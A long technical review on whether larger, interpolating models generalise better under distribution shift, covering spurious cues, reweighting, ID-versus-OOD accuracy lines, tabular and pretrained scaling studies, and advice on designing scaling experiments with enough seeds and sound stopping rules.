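where r_s and r_c are the lengths of μ_s and μ_c, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples from the two environments. With 800 and 100 examples and γ = 1/120, the second factor is about 0.67. Ignoring constants, the classifier fails once r_s² is more than about 1.5 times r_c².

The theorem covers only linear models in settings chosen to make interpolation fail. Its lower bound is the same for every classifier that fits the data with the required margin, so it can't rank models by size. Adding parameters here also means adding inputs, as in plain linear regression.

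### Learning an invariant classifier in two stages

The method in the first part of the theorem splits the data from each environment in half. It uses one half to compute one classifier per environment, w₁ and w₂, by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels. It then uses the other half to choose just two numbers, v₁ and v₂, so that positive examples from both environments get the same average score from the final classifier, v₁w₁ + v₂w₂.

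Apart from noise, each environment's classifier is μ_c + θμ_s for its own θ, so the combination is

(v₁ + v₂)μ_c + (v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂)μ_s

With enough data, the second bracket must be zero for the average scores to be equal. For example, if θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = ½, choosing v₁ = −½ and v₂ = 1 removes the cue entirely and leaves ½μ_c. The first stage can fit its data perfectly, but the second stage fits only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and has much more data than that requires.

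In simulations, Wald and colleagues compared the two-stage method with five existing methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues. The existing methods helped at low dimensions, but once they fitted all the training data, they did little better than plain training, while the two-stage method kept working. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed waterbirds across backgrounds stopped working at around 1,000 random features, roughly where the models began to interpolate. A two-stage version reduced the gap in miss rates by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

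Large interpolating models can have an advantage when inputs change only slightly. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a classifier needs about nd parameters to fit n noisy examples of dimension d while keeping typical inputs far from its decision boundary. Replacing a forest with a lake is a large change, however, and von Berg and colleagues note that they give no bound on OOD error.

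### Recent tests of reweighting and imbalance

Reweighting can still work for a large network if it applies only to the last layer, which has far fewer parameters. *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) showed that large models' bias against rare groups can lie mainly in this layer, and that retraining it or moving the decision threshold can correct the bias.

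Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how much extra weight the rarer class then needs. Let π be that class's share of the data and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples. For Gaussian data and squared loss, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

ρ = R + (R − 1)δ/(2π − δ), with R = (1 − π)/π

If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is R = 4. The formula gives 5 at δ = 0.1, 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. At δ = 0.4 and above, no finite weight equalises the errors. So the weight must increase as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, and reweighting can fail before the interpolation threshold, where the model fits all its data. The formula is for rare classes, but the same framework can handle groups.

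The strongest recent evidence against a simple rule comes from a task without photographs. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five numbers is odd. The spurious cue was whether the largest number is odd. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs that at some point reached 100% accuracy on new examples where the cue is always wrong.

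| Model | Cue right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The larger models did better when the cue was usually right and mostly worse when it was uninformative. This is almost the opposite of the result for reweighted Waterbirds models, where larger size hurt when the imbalance was strong. One likely reason is that the sum determines the label exactly, so a model that learns the true rule has nothing to memorise. The norm argument then gives no reason to expect a large model to favour the cue.

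Chou and Hoang suggest that imbalance helps because the model soon gets the majority examples right, and their training signal fades. The minority examples then dominate and push the model towards the true rule. In the two-layer, two-head models, with the cue right 90% of the time, the minority examples ended up with a training signal about 17 times as strong as the majority's. But the ratio was about 9 in one-layer, one-head models, which never succeeded, so a stronger signal isn't enough.

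*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) interprets similar measurements in the opposite way. In an ordinary classifier trained on CivilComments, the training signal from majority examples quickly vanished, and the signal from minority examples started high but eventually faded too. The paper's explanation is that the spurious cue removes the training signal needed to learn the core features. The two accounts are compatible if generalisation depends on whether the model learns the true rule before it memorises the exceptions, but neither experiment tests this directly.

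The transformer results also depend on how one counts success. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 largest models reached 100% when the cue was right 90% of the time, but 15 of them later went back to relying on the cue. The one-layer models that relied on the cue kept getting minority training examples wrong, so this is partly a comparison between models that can and can't fit their data. On another of the four tasks, which had a three-way label, the order of the one-layer and two-layer models reversed.

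## Natural shifts in tables, images and text

The case for larger models is strongest for natural shifts, such as photographs from a new camera or records from a later year. But in most studies of these shifts, the larger models also do better on in-distribution data, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from size itself.

### Why models fall on a line

Miller and colleagues found straight-line relationships between ID and OOD accuracy using more than 3,000 trained models. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, ID accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a later reconstruction of the same test. Changing a model's size, regularisation or training settings moved it along the line and rarely off it. Their ID accuracies varied widely, so the models were not saturated.

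The lines are straight only on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise. Suppose that the label is y = ±1 and that the inputs have mean yμ and independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w then has a probit-scaled accuracy of w·μ/(σ‖w‖). Now let the shift multiply the mean by α, move it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the standard deviation of the noise by γ. The new accuracy is

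z_OOD = (α/γ) z_ID + β(w·Δ)/(γσ‖w‖)

In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so the last term is only about 1/√d in size. Every classifier therefore lies close to a line with slope α/γ, whatever its size or training method.

For saturated models, the formula implies that a very small difference in ID accuracy can correspond to a much larger difference in OOD accuracy. With a slope of ½, ID accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% correspond to OOD accuracies of 93.9% and 96.9%. A test of 1,000 examples could well detect the OOD difference but can't reliably detect the ID difference. If larger models have better ID accuracy by a margin too small for the test to detect, size may seem to have its own effect on OOD accuracy when the larger models are only further along the same line.

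The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy breaks down if the shift changes the shape of the noise. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, ID accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy. It explained 93% when the noise varied in the same directions as the images.

Camelyon17 is a more worrying exception because the shift is natural. Models classify patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, and the OOD patches come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large even after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model.

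### When better ID scores go with worse OOD scores

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten copies of an image classifier, each pretrained with a different seed, and froze everything except the last layer. They then retrained that layer with ten seeds for 1 to 10 passes over the data, producing 1,000 classifiers. In nearly every copy, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

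The ID accuracies covered a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. This widened the range of scores and made the falling trend obvious. But the trend disappeared when they pooled the original classifiers from all ten copies and kept only those retrained for ten passes. These classifiers had almost the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies.

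They found inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and a set of scientific abstracts from different periods. They suggest that the pattern depends on how severe the shift is. In their account, ID and OOD accuracy rise together under mild shifts, become uncorrelated under larger ones, and can move in opposite directions under still larger ones. Under the most severe shifts, every model fails. They describe this ordering as informal.

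All the Camelyon17 classifiers have the same number of parameters, so these results don't show that larger models are worse. They do weaken one argument for size, the earlier advice not to reduce a model's capacity in the hope of better OOD results. Teney and colleagues criticise this advice because it assumes that ID and OOD accuracy keep rising together.

They also point to a benchmark whose creators reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy when every method scored 98–99% on ID data. Choosing models by their ID scores had left almost no variation in ID accuracy with which OOD accuracy could correlate. Comparing only saturated models creates a similar problem, because it would leave out any small model that does best on shifted data at a slightly lower ID score.

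### One hundred pretrained image models

The most extensive evidence in favour of size comes from pretrained image classifiers. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 of them, with 3 million to 600 million parameters. Their four main datasets each contain several kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one kind as the OOD test and trained on the others. (They also ran Camelyon17, with similar trends.)

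OOD error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size reduced it by roughly the same amount. The trend held in almost all the model families examined. Pretraining the same architecture on more images also reduced OOD error.

The next table compares OOD accuracies for ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and for larger vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The middle column gives the best result from training methods designed for OOD generalisation.

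| Dataset | ResNet-50, plain training | ResNet-50, best special method | Larger vision transformer, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

Choosing a better pretrained model helped far more than choosing a better training method. But the vision transformers differ from ResNet-50 in architecture as well as size, and they were pretrained on 14 million images, so the gains in the table are larger than extra parameters alone would produce.

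Some exceptions show how much pretraining matters at a fixed size. Newer training recipes raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining dataset, by more than five percentage points. After fine-tuning, several of the ResNets trained this way did worse on shifted images than the originals, although another new recipe consistently helped. EfficientNets, whose designers used an automated search to maximise ImageNet accuracy, also did worse on shifted images than expected from their ImageNet scores. Naganuma and colleagues think these ResNets and the EfficientNets were too specialised to ImageNet.

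The 100 models were not saturated, since their ID accuracies still differed after fine-tuning. Where ID accuracy was high, it correlated strongly with OOD accuracy, so the larger models may have done better on shifted images mainly because they were better classifiers in general. This hardly matters to someone choosing a model, for whom a large model with broad pretraining is a sensible default, but it does matter for predicting which of several models with equal ID scores will perform well on shifted images.

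### Comparing sizes at equal ID accuracy

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 2 to 24 layers, on training sets of many sizes. This gave each model a curve of OOD performance against ID performance, and they compared the curves at equal ID performance.

Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given ID score on all three tasks in the study. But at equal ID scores, they did better on shifted data only in sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a review is positive. Size made little difference on average in natural language inference or question answering. This fits the earlier comparison of BERT and ALBERT on HANS.

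Averaging also hid differences between datasets. Among models trained on single sentences from film reviews and tested on whole reviews, the larger ones had better ID accuracy but no better OOD accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since the reviews are paragraphs and extra parameters did not help the models with longer inputs. Similarly, size had a weak effect on how well ordinary transformers trained on parity and variable assignment handled longer inputs.

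This is the best of the pretrained-model comparisons for separating size from ID accuracy. However, a large model reaches the same ID score with fewer training examples, so it has had less opportunity to learn patterns peculiar to those examples. Training on fewer examples, rather than model size, could therefore explain the benefit in sentiment analysis. The models were also matched well below saturation, at about 88% to 95% accuracy in sentiment analysis and lower in inference.

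Size and general ability are also hard to separate in recent language models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. The 14-billion model's score on a coding test rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, while the 8-billion model's rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%. The smallest model gained little or got worse on every test.

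These models were far from saturated, since the two largest scored 66.0% and 47.7% on a hard mathematics test after training. Parameter count also did not predict the gains across families. After training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on an easier mathematics test. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM model, which reasoned less well before this training, went from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough prior knowledge to use such training, and that parameter count is only part of this.

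### Nearly a hundred thousand networks on eight tables

Pretraining complicates all these comparisons. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) avoids this problem by training networks from scratch on tables of records. It uses multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and varies only their width. The study is the largest direct test of parameter count under natural shifts.

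The eight tasks were predicting cooking times, delivery times, travel times, the weather, market movements, flight delays, bank fraud and the relevance of search results. In seven of them, the OOD test covered a later period than the training data, and in the search task it contained queries from a different source. Rubachev and colleagues held out rows from the training period for the ID tests.

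Each network had three hidden layers and one of 11 widths from 64 to 1,936, which gives about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. The experiments covered all 100 combinations of ten learning rates and ten strengths of weight decay at every width. They were repeated on training sets that doubled in size from 10,000 rows to 5.12 million, plus the full data for the larger tables. With 87 combinations of table and training size, there were 87 × 11 × 100 = 95,700 networks.

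They saved each network's predictions throughout training, then used validation scores to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point for each width. They made these choices separately for the ID results, using ID validation data, and for the OOD results, using shifted validation data. Both sets of results come from the same training runs.

On ID tests, larger networks did better on almost all the tables, and the benefit of size grew with the amount of training data. On OOD tests, more data still helped, but larger networks gave little or no consistent improvement. About 100,000 parameters were enough for the best OOD performance on most tables. For a table with 100 input features, a network of that size is only about 200 units wide.

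These networks were not saturated either. ID scores still differed between sizes while OOD scores mostly did not, which is roughly the opposite of the saturated case. Larger networks had better ID performance without a matching OOD gain, though their OOD performance was not generally worse. ID and OOD performance therefore did not rise together along a single line, as they did for the CIFAR-10 models.

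This result has two limits. The total of 95,700 corresponds to one run per combination of settings, so the sweep can't show how often a network of a given size would succeed with different seeds. The OOD curves also describe networks chosen using labelled data from the shifted distribution, which people often don't have.

### How ID validation picks the wrong network

Without shifted validation data, researchers usually tune a model on held-out ID data. Rubachev and colleagues tested how this affects OOD performance, using multilayer perceptrons and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. They changed the validation data while keeping the training data and the amount of tuning the same.

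Whether models were tuned on ID or shifted validation data made little difference with small training sets, but could matter a lot from about a million rows. On the weather, flight-delay and cooking-time tables, networks tuned on ID data kept improving on ID tests as the training set grew, but got worse on shifted tests. Networks tuned on shifted data generally improved or levelled off. Tuning on ID data hurt LightGBM less.

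A constructed example shows why more data can make this worse. Suppose a temporary pattern adds an effect of variance 1 to the target during the training period, and an unrelated effect replaces it later. The model estimates the first effect with noise of variance u, which shrinks as the training set grows, and multiplies its estimate by a number a that depends on tuning. The ID error from this pattern is

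(1 − a)² + a²u

which is lowest at a = 1/(1 + u). In the later period, the estimate is irrelevant and adds a²(1 + u) to the error. Tuning on ID data gives:

| Noise in the estimate (u) | Chosen a | ID error from the pattern | Added OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With little data, the model can't estimate the temporary pattern well, so even ID tuning gives it little weight. With more data, ID tuning gives it a lot of weight, whereas tuning on later data would set a to zero. More data also improves the estimates of lasting patterns, which lowers both errors and can hide the damage until those patterns are well learned.

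The same reasoning might explain why ID tests favour larger networks, which can store more temporary patterns. This is a guess, because Rubachev and colleagues did not identify what their networks learned. They do cite Sanyal and colleagues (2025), who showed that when data has noisy labels and irrelevant features, adding more of it can improve ID performance while worsening OOD performance.

How one uses the shifted validation data also matters. TabPFN is a pretrained model that takes a table's training rows as part of its input instead of adjusting its weights to them. Rubachev and colleagues restricted the training data to make the shift larger, then gave TabPFN 5,000 to 40,000 shifted validation rows along with the training rows. The validation rows helped, especially when training rows were few, but adding more training rows still eventually worsened OOD performance. Multilayer perceptrons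 that used the shifted rows only for tuning were generally more stable, and 5,000 such rows worked about as well as 40,000.

### Crystals larger than any in training

Adding parameters can remove one kind of failure but leave another. In *How Far Can You Grow?*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate atom positions in roughly spherical crystal particles. They trained the models on particles with radii from 8 to 28 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and held out some radii in between for the ID test. The OOD test used radii of 6, 7, 29 and 30 ångströms.

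With about 500,000 parameters, the model MatterGen misplaced atoms by thousands of ångströms, even though the particles were at most 60 ångströms across. With 47 million parameters, its average error was 17.6 on the ID test and 19.8 on the OOD test. The added capacity stabilised generation, but the error still rose with particle radius and was largest at 30 ångströms. Another model, DiffCSP, remained unstable even with 12.4 million parameters.

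Polat and colleagues conclude that the remaining failure at unseen sizes is architectural, but I think their results don't support a claim that strong. The average particle radius is 16 in the ID test and 18 in the OOD test, a ratio of 1.125, and the ratio of MatterGen's OOD error to its ID error is almost exactly the same. Its error seems to grow in proportion to the radius, without a sudden breakdown outside the training range.

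The larger MatterGen is also far from saturation. Its average error on the ID test is 17.6, while placing every atom at the centre of the particle would give about 12.4. ADiT, a different architecture, had an error of 7.15 with about 500,000 parameters. So MatterGen needed the extra capacity to work at all, but the experiment can't show how capacity affects a model that already fits the training sizes.

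### Rare tasks in pretraining

If size often helps pretrained models but barely helps networks trained on tables, one reason may be what larger models learn during pretraining. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models learn rare and complex tasks that smaller models miss even with unlimited data.

Their theory concerns a linear model that learns several tasks through one shared layer of width N. Each task k makes up a share πₖ of the training data and depends on its own set of features, where feature j accounts for variance λₖⱼ in the answers. The best shared layer keeps the N features with the largest values of

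uₖⱼ = πₖλₖⱼ

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and λ is 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on for both. The common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's first feature has a value of 0.05, so it ranks fifth. A model of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, while a model of width 5 learns this feature, which accounts for 61% of the rare task.

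Increasing the width from 4 to 5 raises the explained variance only from 82% to 85% on the training mixture, but from 0% to 61% on a test made up entirely of the rare task. Models with similar average ID scores can therefore perform very differently when a shift makes a rare task common, as with the rare groups in Waterbirds.

Width also affects whether a model retains what it learns about a rare task. In a narrow model, updates from the common tasks keep overwriting the rare task's features before its next examples arrive. A wide model can fit the common tasks almost completely, and their updates then become small. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. The narrow models learned a little from each batch and then lost it, while the wide ones accumulated what they learned.

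They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks mixed in. The tasks were comparing two symbols according to a hidden order and modular addition. The examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks well enough to answer new examples. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed for the comparison task, whereas in a 1-billion-parameter model the overlap averaged close to zero.

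The smaller models failed the rare tasks on ID examples, so they were not saturated on those tasks, and neither task involved a shift. The experiment supports the prediction that size should help most when the shifted data require something that was present but rare in training. It gives no reason to expect size to help with a pattern that first appears after the training period, as can happen in the tables. Even for rare tasks, Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples may be more efficient than using a larger model.

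## How to design a scaling study when every model fits

The large comparisons on natural shifts did not hold ID accuracy near its maximum, and many of the controlled experiments changed depth, computation or training time along with parameter count. To avoid both problems, researchers have to decide before the main runs which models to compare, when to stop training them, how hard to make the OOD test and how many seeds to use.

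### Vary width, depth and sharing separately

A study that scales every dimension of a model at once can show that size matters, but not which part of it. Four designs are enough to separate the main possibilities. The parameters and computation in this constructed table are relative to the base model and exclude the input and output layers.

| Design | Width | Distinct blocks | Times each block runs | Parameters | Computation per token |
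|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | w | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide | 2w | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Deep | w | 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Looped | w | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The wide and deep models have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of compute, so any difference in their results comes from their shape. The deep and looped models apply the same number of blocks, but the deep one has four times as many parameters. Comparing these two comes closest to isolating the effect of parameter count, although reusing blocks also pushes a model towards repeating one operation.

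A scaling study also needs to define width, because adding attention heads doesn't always add parameters. In Zhao and colleagues' models, each added head made the layers wider and so increased the parameter count. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers with either two or four heads per layer, but the heads divided up a fixed width of 64, so the parameter count stayed the same. They found that the number of heads had no significant effect on OOD accuracy and describe this as a result about width, but it doesn't show whether parameter count has an effect.

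### Retune the learning rate at each size

If every model uses the same learning rate, an apparent effect of size may arise only because that rate suits some sizes better than others. This may have caused the dip in counting accuracy.

Saturated ID scores can't show which rate is best. As with the tabular networks, it is better to tune the rate on shifted validation data, which must be separate from the final OOD test. Without such data, researchers can report results at several rates and check whether the model sizes rank in the same order at each one.

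The tuning runs should not count towards the final result. Suppose five learning rates all have a true success probability of 50%, and each is run with four seeds. The best-looking rate will succeed in about 78% of its runs on average, by luck. A model size that gets more tuning will therefore look better unless the final comparison uses new seeds.

### When to stop training

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and stopped each one when its training loss reached 0.01. They argue that stopping after a fixed number of steps would be unfair because faster-learning models would fit the data more closely, and training loss alone could then predict much of the difference in generalisation. They used loss instead of training accuracy because models that have reached 100% accuracy can't be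 distinguished by accuracy.

Stopping every model at the same loss removes this problem but can create another if OOD accuracy improves late in training. Suppose a small and a large model would both learn the general rule at step 5,000. The small model reaches the target loss at step 8,000 and passes the OOD test. The large one reaches it at step 1,000, stops training and fails. Researchers would conclude that size hurts OOD generalisation, although both models would have passed if trained for 8,000 steps.

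Late changes are common enough to matter. All 270 of Li and colleagues' models reached at least 99% ID accuracy, but by the end of training only 53% had settled near either of the two rules that fit the training data. In the grammar experiments, many successes came long after ID accuracy had stopped improving.

Comparing models after very long training can also mislead. The small Mamba-2 model trained on short sequences lost its ability to retrieve passkeys from longer texts as training went on. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) cites work by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy eventually collapsed to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. If large models collapse sooner, a comparison at the last step would make them look incapable of learning a rule that they had learned and then lost.

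A study can avoid choosing between these stopping rules by saving each model when it first reaches the target loss, then again after 3, 10, 30 and 100 times as many steps. If the ranking of model sizes changes between early and late checkpoints, size is affecting the speed of learning or forgetting, and the report should give both results. The report should also include models that never reach the target loss. Jiang and colleagues discarded fewer than 5% of their models, but if most of those were the same size, that size would look better than it is.

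Measurements of a model's internals also depend on when in training they are taken. Truong tracked the effective rank of the input layer (roughly, how many independent directions its weights use) in networks that learned modular arithmetic. Between the first rise in test accuracy and a much later point in training, the rank fell from about 46 to 42 in one setting and from about 48 to 12 in another. A plateau isn't always final, because the rank in some models levelled off and later fell again.

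### Leave room for scores to differ

An OOD test is of little use if every model scores near zero or near 100%, so it helps to test several levels of difficulty. In the ball-swapping task, for example, size had a visible effect mainly at 20–40 swaps. Researchers can use pilot runs to find a range of lengths or shift strengths that includes both easy and hard levels, then fix the levels before training the final models.

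A study that tests several levels can also report the length at which accuracy first falls below 50%. This number can keep rising after the models solve the easier levels. The study should report it alongside a continuous measure, such as the loss on the worst token, because exact-match accuracy can exaggerate small differences.

The threshold for counting a run as successful also matters. Li and colleagues' models had to decide whether strings of brackets were valid. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both tests. A model could therefore learn to check only the counts or to check the nesting. The OOD strings, such as "())(", had equal counts but bad nesting, and OOD accuracy was the share of these strings that a model rejected.

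Eighteen of the one-layer models scored about 55% on this test. They only rejected strings that began with a closing bracket, which about 55% of the OOD strings did, and had learned neither rule well enough to apply it there. A threshold of 50% would count all eighteen as successes. Before setting the threshold, it helps to work out the score that each likely shortcut would get, and then to check whether the conclusion changes at other thresholds.

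### How many seeds are enough

For each model size, a study should plot every run and report the success probability, its confidence interval and the mean score of the successful runs, because the mean over all runs can fall while the successful runs improve, as in counting. Hartigan's dip test, which Zhao and colleagues used, checks whether the scores depart from a single cluster by more than chance would explain.

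Each run should have new starting weights and a new data order. Li and colleagues found that the two affected OOD accuracy about equally. In each setting, they combined five sets of starting weights with three data orders. The resulting 15 runs are not fully independent, because some share their starting weights or data order.

Three seeds per size are far too few for most questions about success rates. Suppose the true success probability is 0.5 at a small size and 0.7 at a large one. With three runs at each size, the large size has more successes only 54% of the time. The two sizes tie 28% of the time, and the small size has more successes 17% of the time. Even if all three large models succeed and all three small ones fail, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p = 0.10.

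The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For success probabilities q₁ and q₂ with average q̄, the number of seeds needed at each size is approximately

n = [1.96√(2q̄(1 − q̄)) + 0.84√(q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂))]² / (q₂ − q₁)²

For 0.5 and 0.7, this gives 93 seeds per size. Detecting a difference between 0.5 and 0.6 would take 388 seeds per size, and between 0.5 and 0.9 it would take 20. By the same approximation, a study with ten seeds per size has about a 14% chance of detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.7. The chance rises to about 74% with 80 seeds and about 98% with 200.

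Training this many models is feasible when the models are small. Zhao and colleagues' counting runs took at most two hours each on one graphics processor, so two sizes with 93 seeds each would take at most 372 hours. Li and colleagues trained all their bracket models in about 25 processor-hours.

Comparing only two sizes can't reveal a U-shape. If the success probability rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 across five evenly spaced sizes, detecting the trend takes about 76 seeds per size, or 380 runs. This is about twice as many runs as two sizes would need, but the study could also detect a large dip in the middle.

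### A statistical model of success

A logistic model can combine runs from several sizes, architectures and tasks. It describes the success probability q through its log-odds:

log(q/(1 − q)) = α + β log₁₀P + A + T

where P is the parameter count, A is a constant for each architecture and T is a constant for each task. The coefficient β is the change in log-odds when the parameter count grows tenfold. An increase from 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to β = 0.85. The same β would raise a success probability of 0.10 to 0.21, or one of 0.90 to 0.95, so the predictions always stay between 0 and 1.

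This simple version assumes that size has the same effect everywhere, which the experiments on counting and state tracking contradict. With the four designs above, a study can replace log P with separate terms for width, the number of distinct blocks and the number of times each block runs. It should also let the effect of size differ between tasks and architectures, and include a squared term to allow for a U-shaped effect.

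In the bracket models, weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn the nesting rule but pushed one- and three-layer models towards the counting rule. A regression with one coefficient for depth, another for weight decay and no interaction term would average these opposite effects and would not describe any of the depths well.

Sizes at which every run fails need separate treatment. If success is impossible at those sizes, their log-odds are minus infinity, and including a few of them can make the fitted effect of size look enormous even if size has no effect above the minimum needed to succeed. One solution is to estimate that minimum first, then fit the logistic model only to sizes at which some runs succeed. The number of tasks also limits what the logistic model can show, because a thousand seeds on one task provide very little evidence about how size affects another.

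### Rank correlation within one hyperparameter

Rank correlation is a simpler way to summarise whether larger models do better. Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's version, which compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

As with the swap-tracking models, pooling different architectures can make this number misleading, and can even reverse its sign. Suppose three looped models with 1, 2 and 3 million parameters score 60%, 70% and 80%, while three ordinary transformers with 10, 20 and 30 million score 20%, 30% and 40%. Larger models do better within each family, so τ is 1 in both. But in all nine pairs that mix the families, the smaller model scores higher, so τ across all six models is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

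Jiang and colleagues therefore computed τ among models that differed in only one hyperparameter, such as depth or learning rate, and averaged it over all settings of the other hyperparameters. They then averaged the results for the seven hyperparameters to get a score they call Ψ. A measure that captured depth perfectly but ordered models of equal depth at random would have a τ of 0.362 over all their models, but a Ψ of only 0.11.

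A measure can predict well on average and still fail consistently on particular comparisons. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested 24 measures, each meant to predict which of two models would generalise better. They compared settings that differed in one respect, with ten seeds per setting. Every measure had at least one comparison that it got wrong with every combination of seeds. They therefore argue for judging a measure by its worst case instead of its average.

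Noise was also a serious problem in their comparisons of width, where only 328 of 4,000 changes altered the ID error by more than the random variation between runs. Without a filter to remove the rest, most of the evidence about width would have come from differences too small to trust.

### Why ID scaling curves can't forecast OOD scores

Researchers often fit a power law to the error of models of increasing size and extend it to larger ones:

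error = E + a/Pᵇ

where E is the error that remains however large the model gets. When ID scores are saturated, the data contain almost no information about a and b. Distinguishing error rates of 0.10% and 0.08% with 80% power takes about 350,000 separate test examples per model, whereas a typical test has a few thousand.

Training loss can vary more, but part of that variation is irrelevant. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its output scores by a constant above 1 lowers its loss without changing any answer. A fitted curve could therefore predict a larger model's loss accurately without showing whether that model has learned the general rule.

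Even a perfect forecast of ID error would not be enough to predict OOD error. The linear model with d copies of one feature has zero ID error at every size, but its OOD error can rise, fall or change direction as size increases, depending on the shift. The power law above can't change direction, and it predicts one value per size, while OOD scores often form two clusters. When Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of a language model with different seeds, the training losses formed one smooth cluster, but the losses on exam questions formed several.

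An ID curve can help forecast OOD accuracy when ID and OOD accuracy are known to follow a stable line, as they do for many image classifiers. But researchers need OOD data to establish that line, and it is least useful near saturation, where small errors in the ID forecast become large errors in the OOD forecast.

### Norms, margins and sharpness as rivals to size

If parameter count is a poor predictor, some other property of the trained model might do better. Theorists have proposed many candidates, called complexity measures, mostly to explain the generalisation gap, the difference between training and in-distribution test performance. A good measure should be larger for models with a larger gap.

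Norm measures depend on the size of the weights. To compute the path norm, for example, you multiply the weights along each path from input to output, square each product, add up the squares and take the square root. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Sharpness is how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in the weights.

The table gives some of Jiang and colleagues' results for their main set of 2,187 image classifiers. Positive numbers mean that a larger value of the measure went with a larger gap.

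| Measure | When only depth varied | When only width varied | Average over seven hyperparameters (Ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.154 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.434 |
| Parameter norm | 0.330 | −0.170 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.311 |
| Inverse margin | 0.758 | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.516 |

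Parameter count has negative scores because the larger models had smaller generalisation gaps. Its average of −0.154 understates how well it predicts, since it doesn't change with the other five hyperparameters and so scores zero on each. With its sign reversed, it predicted almost as well as the path norm when only depth or width varied. Sharpness did best overall because it also responded to changes in training settings such as learning rate and batch size.

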